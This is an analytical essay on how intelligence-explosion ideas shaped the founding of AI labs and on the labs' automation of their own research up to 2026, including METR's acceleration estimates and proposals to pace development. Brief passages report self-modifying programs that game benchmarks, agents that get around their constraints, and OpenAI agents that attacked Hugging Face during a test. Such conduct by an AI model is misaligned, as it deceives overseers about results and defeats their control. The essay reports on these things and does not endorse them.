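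Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is good evidence that its founders meant what they said, because they gave up a chance to be first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the attention and customers that Anthropic might have had. Anthropic released Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. But its restraint could not delay the race for long, because another company was ready to start it.

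The main reply to the objection is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for cautious developers to be among the leaders. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage that the commenter kouteiheika quotes sceptically. The commenter worries that a few rich and powerful people will monopolise the technology in secret, as OpenAI originally feared Google would.

Anthropic's leaders also hope to change how other companies behave, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". According to Fortune (2025), he notes that Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of promises not to develop or release more capable models without matching safeguards. In 2022 he had described how such promises might become binding. He argued that laws written before a technology exists often fail, but that governments can adopt practices companies have already tested.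 Other leading labs did publish similar policies, which suggests that a competitor can spread safety practices as well as speed up development. It is hard to tell whether those labs would have written their policies without Anthropic, or whether the policies will survive when following them becomes expensive.

Anthropic's conduct since 2022 has strengthened the objection. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier and would release only second-best models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advances, without clearly announcing a change of policy. Anyone who joined or funded the company because of that impression had good reason to feel misled, even if no one had made a formal promise.

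Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have competed after ChatGPT, so a third company probably added less pressure than the second had. But by 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, and its rivals had to respond to whatever it released. Its influence on safety also depends on staying near the front, so it always has a reason to keep up. In Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Dario Amodei acknowledged that balancing safety with commercial pressure is difficult.

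## How much of the founding of AI labs the premise explains

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". He has also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

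Altman's statement is the strongest testimony that the Singularity Institute's ideas led to the labs. However, he was recalling events seven years after OpenAI opened, and he was not a neutral witness. Yudkowsky had been blaming Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity, and telling Yudkowsky that he had brought it closer was an effective reply. But Altman had no obvious commercial motive for saying so, and other evidence bears on all three claims.

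The claim about DeepMind holds up best. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel then provided most of their initial funding. Demis Hassabis had already been trying to reach Thiel and might have managed it without Yudkowsky.

Some evidence also supports the claim that Yudkowsky got people interested. The profile's writer regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who admit that Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. Many of them probably joined existing labs, though, so this is better evidence about who works at the labs than about why anyone founded them.

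The claim about OpenAI is the hardest to check. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls many dinners about AI in 2015, including many with Elon Musk, and complains that people have made a myth of one of them. Altman had read Nick Bostrom, who drew heavily on Yudkowsky, and had taken advice from the institute's former director, so Yudkowsky's influence is very plausible. But "critical" could mean that Yudkowsky persuaded the founders that AGI was possible, that it was dangerous, or that they should build it before someone else did. Yudkowsky would have rejected the last of these. Altman also wrote about AGI, not about machines that improve themselves, and a person can come to believe in AGI without having a firm view on self-improvement.

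Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this", Big Think reports. By 2023 he wanted to halt all development of powerful AI, with international agreements that would let governments bomb a data centre that violated them, according to TIME (2023). In the DT Next profile he calls OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the other labs' and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but says the law should treat all the companies the same.

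If Altman is right, the institute had roughly the opposite of the effect it wanted. It argued that somebody could build a machine that would decide the future, and that nobody should build it before knowing how to make it safe. It isn't surprising that the first claim spread further among people who start companies, since it gave ambitious people something to do, and following the second meant waiting for a theory that might never come.

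### Google Brain and Facebook AI Research

Two other labs from the same years were founded without the premise. Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford University started Google Brain in 2011 as a part-time project to find out what very large neural networks could do with Google's computers. In 2012, the team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces. Google was soon using neural networks for speech recognition on Android phones.

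Ng was ambitious. He liked the idea that the brain uses one general learning method for most of what it does, which suggested that a computer might do the same. But he didn't expect such a program to escape its makers' control. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

Facebook AI Research began in December 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, to run it. LeCun also hoped to see machines as intelligent as people one day, but he has called the fear that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

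So people could take a serious interest in general intelligence without Good's argument. They didn't need a separate company either, since both labs belonged to businesses that could immediately use better translation, speech recognition and image labelling. DeepMind and OpenAI had no such products when they started, and had to find people who would fund work on AGI itself.

LeCun's lab published most of its work and gave away its software, including PyTorch, a set of programming tools that OpenAI later adopted. It did so largely because academics wanted to keep publishing, so OpenAI's early habit of sharing its research needs no special explanation. But OpenAI's founders also privately expected to become less open as AGI approached. That expectation does need explaining, because LeCun had no such plan.

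Safety research differed more. Google Brain contributed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper on practical questions such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that its instructions don't mention. But the paper's two lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, both later co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei had discussed the Singularity Institute's views with Holden Karnofsky five years before the paper. So even at Google Brain, some of the best-known safety work came from a person who knew the older arguments, though he had doubted much of what the institute believed.

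Labs that didn't start from the premise had at least as much influence on how modern AI works. In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published the Transformer in "Attention Is All You Need". They were trying to improve machine translation. The usual networks read a sentence one word at a time, carrying a summary forward as they went. The Transformer instead compares all the words in parallel, which suits AI chips much better and makes it practical to train very large models. It is the "T" in GPT, and nearly all leading language models use some version of it.

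The labs that took AGI seriously still did original work. OpenAI trained its first GPT model within a year of the Transformer paper and then committed more heavily than Google to making models larger, although Google had far more computers. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers also developed an important method for training a model from human judgements. In their 2017 experiment, a person repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The researchers, who included Amodei, Paul Christiano and Shane Legg, wanted a way to give a machine goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

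Without the premise, researchers would probably still have invented the Transformer and built large language models. Companies with less reason to hurry might have released these models some years later, as features of search engines and phones. Far fewer people would have been working on alignment by then. This is a guess, but it fits Google's history of building chatbots before ChatGPT and being slow to release them.

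### Companies founded on self-improvement

By 2026 some companies were putting self-improvement in their names. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, opened an RSI (recursive self-improvement) Lab that year to redesign "the AI development process itself with AI". David Ha and Llion Jones, who both came from Google, had founded Sakana with Ren Ito in 2023. Jones had co-written the Transformer paper.

Sakana AI presents the lab as a continuation of two years of work. In 2024 the company and its academic partners had a language model invent and program a new method for training language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025. Another Sakana agent finished first in a programming contest with 804 human participants by learning from its own failed attempts. The company plans to build models designed to act as agents, use them to run an automated scientist, and have that scientist build better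 models. Eventually the agents would write and test the code of the models they run on.

Sakana argues that self-improvement can work on a modest amount of computing power. It points out that its ShinkaEvolve program, which searches for better programs much as AlphaEvolve does, needed only 150 samples to solve one kind of problem. If so, Sakana argues, self-improvement could become a public good instead of a "winner-take-all" asset, and countries such as Japan could compete. OpenAI's founders had feared that the same feedback loop would let one project win everything. One gap in Sakana's argument is that a company with a hundred times as many computers could adopt the efficient method too, and would probably get more out of it.

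Sakana is unusually specific about what goes wrong. It has seen programs change themselves in ways that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and agents that got around their constraints. Douglas Lenat had much the same problems with EURISKO.

The new start-ups have raised a lot of money. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 and had raised $335 million by January 2026. They plan to use AI to design better chips, train better AI on those chips, and then use that AI to design the next chips. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop also belong to this group.

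Dean's case is interesting because he had also started Google Brain. In 2026, people don't need to have read Good or Yudkowsky to believe that AI can help design AI, because programmers now see it happen at work. A founder in 2010 had only the argument, so Legg's thesis is much better evidence of conviction than the name of a company founded in 2025, when the phrase was becoming useful for raising money.

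The phrase became fashionable after Anthropic's June 2026 report on how much of its own work AI was doing. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, a company Ng founded, noted that other organisations took advantage of the attention, and listed Sakana's new lab as an example. It quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest very large seed rounds were going to start-ups "focused on this trend". It also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found some marketing in Anthropic's report and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A start-up's claims can likewise combine the two. The newsletter's own view is that self-improvement without people remains distant, so Ng's company and Dean's now seem to have rather different expectations.

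### Deep learning, talent, profit and rivalry

The most obvious rival explanation is that neural networks started to work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. AlexNet's success explains Facebook's lab well, since Zuckerberg hired LeCun the following year. It can't explain why DeepMind opened in 2010 or Google Brain in 2011, although earlier progress in speech recognition may have helped both.

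Deep learning explains why OpenAI looked feasible, but it doesn't fully explain the project's aim. According to Fortune (2025), Altman has said that "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", two years after AlexNet, and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. He may be exaggerating, since Google had just bought DeepMind, but he has a point. Although AlexNet persuaded technology companies that neural networks were useful, most of them responded by improving their products.

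Deep learning changed what believers in an intelligence explosion expected. In a February 2016 letter, which OpenAI published, Musk expressed surprise that researchers were taking so long to work out the concepts behind AGI. "It doesn't sound super hard," he wrote, suggesting that linking many deep networks together was probably at least part of the answer. Someone who thinks AGI may not be very hard to build has reason to fear a competitor even if no program ever rewrites itself.

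Competition for talent was already fierce. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, describes in his book "Genius Makers" (2021) how Hinton and two of his students formed a company with no product and auctioned it in December 2012. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and Google won at $44 million. With so few experts available, a new lab had to give them a reason to join. This accounts for much of how OpenAI presented itself, and for the effort Altman put into recruiting Sutskever, whom he says he "stalked" at a conference. But competition for talent is a poor explanation for why anyone wanted the lab, and OpenAI's first researchers could have earned more elsewhere.

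The profit motive easily explains Google Brain and Facebook AI Research. It also can't be ruled out for DeepMind's investors, because venture capitalists regularly bet small sums on unlikely projects that could bring enormous returns. It doesn't fit OpenAI's start well, since a non-profit is a poor way to get rich, but it fits the company's later behaviour much better. Altman had feared concentrated power in 2015, but in October 2022 he told the board that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers, before the rival company Stability or someone else did. He thought this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email Willison reproduced from the court case.

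Anthropic is a mixed case. By 2021 GPT-3 had shown that language models could become a business, so Anthropic's founders could reasonably expect to do well. But they could have expected the same if they had stayed at OpenAI, and in 2022 they held back Claude when releasing it might have made them famous.

Personal rivalry explains the founding of OpenAI better than that of any other lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that Hassabis meant to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to make it safe. In his account, which Windows Central reports, Musk, Altman and Sutskever ruined that plan by launching OpenAI because they feared Hassabis would become a dictator. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later, so he is not a first-hand witness, but the founders expressed the same fear in letters from 2016 and 2017. Distrust also divided those who left OpenAI for Anthropic from those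 who stayed.

However, rivalry depended partly on what the founders believed about AI. Musk could dislike Larry Page or distrust Hassabis for ordinary reasons, but the fear that a rival would become a dictator makes sense only if AGI, unlike a better search engine, would give its owner that kind of power. The founders seldom said whether they expected this to require an intelligence explosion.

The premise therefore explains less about the later labs, because funding them required less of an unusual belief as the technology improved. It matters most for DeepMind's first funding, since in 2010 neither deep learning nor the market gave investors much reason to pay for AGI. By 2015, the broader belief that AGI would be decisive, combined with rivalry and recent results, was enough to start OpenAI, and the possibility of a fast takeoff was one more reason for alarm. By 2021, an ordinary investor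 could find commercial reasons to back Anthropic.

### Critics who see an ideology

Some critics think this gives the founders' reasoning too much credit. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the overlapping movements that the acronym stands for: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of creating a superior kind of being, and that they inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres would also rather people built systems with defined jobs, because engineers can test those but can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

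They are right about many of the personal connections. Yudkowsky came from the extropians, and the same few donors keep appearing in the labs' early history. But the acronym covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, for example, would ban the machine that Altman is trying to build. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes replied in 2023 that the label works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out futurists on the political left. The origin of an argument also doesn't determine whether it is correct. And a history of AGI as the work of these movements is hard to reconcile with the role of Google's translation researchers, who supplied its most important design without any evident interest in a superior being.

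These replies do not refute the engineering argument. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe.

Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since 2019, focuses more on what the belief allows companies to do. In "Empire of AI" (2025) she compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring progress. Her examples include Kenyan workers who read violent and abusive text for less than $2 an hour so that OpenAI could filter it. She argues that a company that promises to save humanity can excuse almost any harm it does along the way. Her reporting does not suggest that the belief was merely a cover story. She describes Sutskever telling colleagues in 2023 that they would need a bunker before releasing AGI, a private remark that was unlikely to be meant as publicity. But even a sincere belief can give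 a company an excuse for harming workers.

In MIT Technology Review in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that AGI is so loosely defined that its arrival can always be a few years off, and that failed predictions don't discourage believers, who feel they have seen a truth others have missed. Yudkowsky's and Good's missed dates fit this description. Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028 does not, because it is specific enough to be wrong. Conspiracy theories also usually involve secret plotters, but these founders announced their aims at conferences and on blogs.

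Reviewers of Yudkowsky's 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" were harsher. The New Statesman (2025) critic thought that taking Yudkowsky seriously harms everyone, and that a debate supposedly about code and microchips keeps turning into one about the end of the world. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, also disliked the book but granted that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind meet its first funder. Religious language is common in this history, and Thiel has said that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist. But a prediction that resembles a religious one can still come true, and it should be judged on the evidence about machines.

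Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the prediction itself. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because somebody has to turn each new method into a product, and then hospitals, courts and companies have to learn to use it safely. They also expect people to remain in control throughout.

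Narayanan and Kapoor think the premise is a bad forecast and also leads to bad policy. Someone who expects a single superintelligence will want to keep the technology in a few trustworthy hands. They think this makes society more fragile, because so much then depends on those few, and would prefer many ordinary defences against misuse and accidents. The blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier inventions, often without waiting for their institutions. Later that year, members of the two camps wrote down what they agreed on, including that AI would stop being a normal technology if truly general systems arrived and came into wide use within a decade.

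Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals and weakest for AI companies, which can start using a new research tool as soon as it works. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, a lead of a few months would matter much less than OpenAI's founders thought when they set out to catch DeepMind.

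## The labs automate their own research, 2023–2026

### From a safety plan to a deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to have AI do AI research, and presented it as a safety measure. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new "superalignment" team, argued that people could not reliably supervise machines much more intelligent than themselves. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on large amounts of computing power, and use it to work out how to align its more capable successors. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team aimed to succeed within four years.

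Good had hoped in 1965 that his machine would tell people how to keep it under control. The superalignment plan was a more practical version of this idea, because the machine giving the advice would be only about as capable as the people checking it. But alignment research requires mostly the same skills as other AI research, such as training models and interpreting experiments, so anyone who built the automated researcher could also use it to make models more capable.

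Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but no longer limited it to alignment.

In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. He also described two slower loops, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots build more robots. Robin Hanson had expected growth to accelerate across the whole economy in roughly this way, so Altman's essay combines both sides of the 2008 debate without choosing between them.

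That October Altman announced two internal goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might "totally fail". On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. By an intern it means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, and some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

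This definition is generous. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises newer figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. An agent that usually fails at a day's work alone may still manage some longer tasks, especially with help. But OpenAI chose and defined the goal and judged the result, so the announcement is better evidence of what the company is trying to build than of how far it has got.

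### Thresholds for AI that speeds up research

The leading labs also wrote down in advance how much automation would worry them:

- OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a "High" level, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. At the "Critical" level AI can do the research by itself. One sign of this would be that improvements as large as a new model generation took a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months.
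- Anthropic's 2024 policy set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. It set the upper one at an acceleration that would fit two average years of progress from 2018–2024 into one.
- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress, and another for AI that could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at a similar cost.

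A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

These rules are good evidence that the premise influenced the labs. Fear of criminals or of a scandal can explain why a company would set a threshold for help with weapons or hacking, but not why it would set one for how quickly it improves its own models. However, the rules require little of a company until a model crosses a threshold, and the companies mostly decide for themselves whether that has happened.

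If a company sets its threshold at a certain pace of progress, it will learn late that it has crossed it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, points out that nobody can observe an acceleration in capabilities until a model already has them. A company can test for a skill earlier, but by February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work. Its risk report that month therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

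METR criticised the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, which did not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 45 per cent chance. Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five individually and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people towards low answers.

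METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Its more important objection was that AI could make progress massively faster without reaching the threshold of fully automating AI research. For example, people might still choose the overall direction while AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results.

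### How much of the work AI does

Good's argument depends on a machine that can design machines. The labs' simplest measurements track how much of this design work AI already does. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. But this figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, and a program can write most of the code without causing an intelligence explosion, as compilers have done with machine code for decades.

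The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what the figure implies if work other than coding is the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on work such as planning and checking, and every piece of code needs both. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could only double the amount of finished code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have filled at least seven eighths of the day.

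Few engineers work like that, so probably either AI has sped up some of the other work too, or much of the new code is code nobody would have written before. Anthropic gives an example of such code. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on them, so the company did not save four years of work.

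Amdahl's law is the rule in computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes about five times as fast. If AI does its share instantly, the job goes only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude can produce code faster than people can review it. The company now has another copy of Claude read every proposed change. It calculated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website, so the automatic reviewer helps but can't yet replace human reviewers.

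OpenAI measured its agents' running time instead of their code. By mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, often from several agents running at once. By October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI. An hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour in which it solves a problem, and a faster agent would add less time for the same work. The figure therefore shows mainly that researchers find agents worth running. At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 in August and $2,400 in October, although OpenAI does not have to pay list prices.

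OpenAI also reported that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It could not say how much of this was due to agents, because it had also acquired many more computers. A smaller but perhaps more convincing piece of evidence is that attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours where researchers took broken experiments to other teams, and one team stopped holding them.

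In September Anthropic tried to measure its AI research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rated each kind of work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none had reached AL5.

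*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The Rundown AI adds that Anthropic weighted the tasks by how much human working time they take.

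Claude was thus rating Claude, and if it misunderstood "most of a task", the result could change a great deal. The scale also exaggerates sudden changes. If Claude's share of a common type of task rises from 45 to 55 per cent, all of that work can move up a level. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in six months. But the index covers planning, experiments and analysis as well as code, so it is more relevant to Good's argument than the other figures are.

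### Whether AI does it better than people

Good also required the machine to be a better designer than the people who made it. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, a larger and more capable model, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

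The speedups are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that their size depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains large models, so AlphaEvolve saved only 1 per cent of Gemini's training time. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and programs have done well under those conditions since EURISKO designed its fleets.

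In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had worked on in 2023. The score measures how far this supervision raises the strong model from the weak supervisor's own performance (0 per cent) towards what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers (100 per cent). Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent after roughly a week. The agents scored 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another.

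This comes close to the automated alignment researcher that Sutskever and Leike wanted. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents may have mostly found what worked in that particular test, as EURISKO did when it gave its ships crews of 101.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. In its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments at which a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

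Anthropic had picked moments when the person did badly. When it repeated the test with 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. To know how good a model's judgement is in ordinary research, we would need to know how often researchers choose badly. The judge also knew that the person's idea had failed, whereas nobody had tried the model's idea, and this favoured the model. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more reliable than either number, because both models had the same advantages.

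OpenAI found that its agents needed a lot of human guidance. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded between February and July. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. That share probably slightly understates the agents' influence, since deciding what to study takes much less text than writing the code to study it, but people clearly still make most of the decisions about what to study.

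Performance also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in the November figures, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about poor judgement and "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about how to train the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

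If that is right, an AI has helped come up with the ideas for a better AI as well as write the code. This is the most direct example so far of the step Good cared about, although it is unclear from "helped" how much Codex contributed, and the evidence comes from interviews rather than measurements. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Whether progress has sped up

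An intelligence explosion also requires AI to speed up research. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's criticism of the February survey concerned a different and much smaller group, but its doubts about self-reports also apply here. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. However, there is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

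Progress also depends on computing power, so even a correct figure for how much faster individual researchers work would not measure how much faster research advances. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that staff would need a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed to double the overall pace. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a sceptical reply published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast. It therefore treats a true fourfold gain as a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so the poll alone is very little help in judging how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace.

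The best independent estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

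METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its rivals tune their models more to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

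The index covers well-specified tasks, which AI is also best at improving, and progress on vaguer tasks may have been slower. More computing power or a new training method could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI was doing little AI research then, so the pace of progress can nearly double for other reasons. This earlier jump can't explain METR's result, because METR's comparison period begins at almost the same date.

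Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in detail, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible reason, and it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors. TIME's reporter had similar difficulties in mind when he called another report on the labs' plans a rare look at a secretive race (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*).

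Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes what Anthropic kept out of its public risk report in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the speedup might well have passed that level. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic had set its upper threshold at a factor of 2 in 2024. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

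METR's estimate supports the claim that AI now improves AI substantially, but it doesn't show that the improvements compound. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then gave no further speedup, it would resemble the man in Yudkowsky's example who buys one bond and spends the interest. Evidence of an explosion would have to show that the pace rises with each new model because of the previous model's work. A single ratio for a whole year can't show that, and in the simple growth model, runaway and fading growth look almost the same at first. The measurements may also get worse when they are most needed, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

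### The premise as an argument for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Earlier that month, OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which made it easier to imagine automated researchers doing things nobody had asked for.

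In its September report, OpenAI announced the research intern and warned that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with an AI that remains aligned. It added that it can't assume safety research will keep up. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Fortune (2026) reported that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

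Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown that month in "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In a second part, published in November, he proposed specific laws. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test the models, independent evaluators would work inside the labs, and the government could block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model much stronger than the last to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

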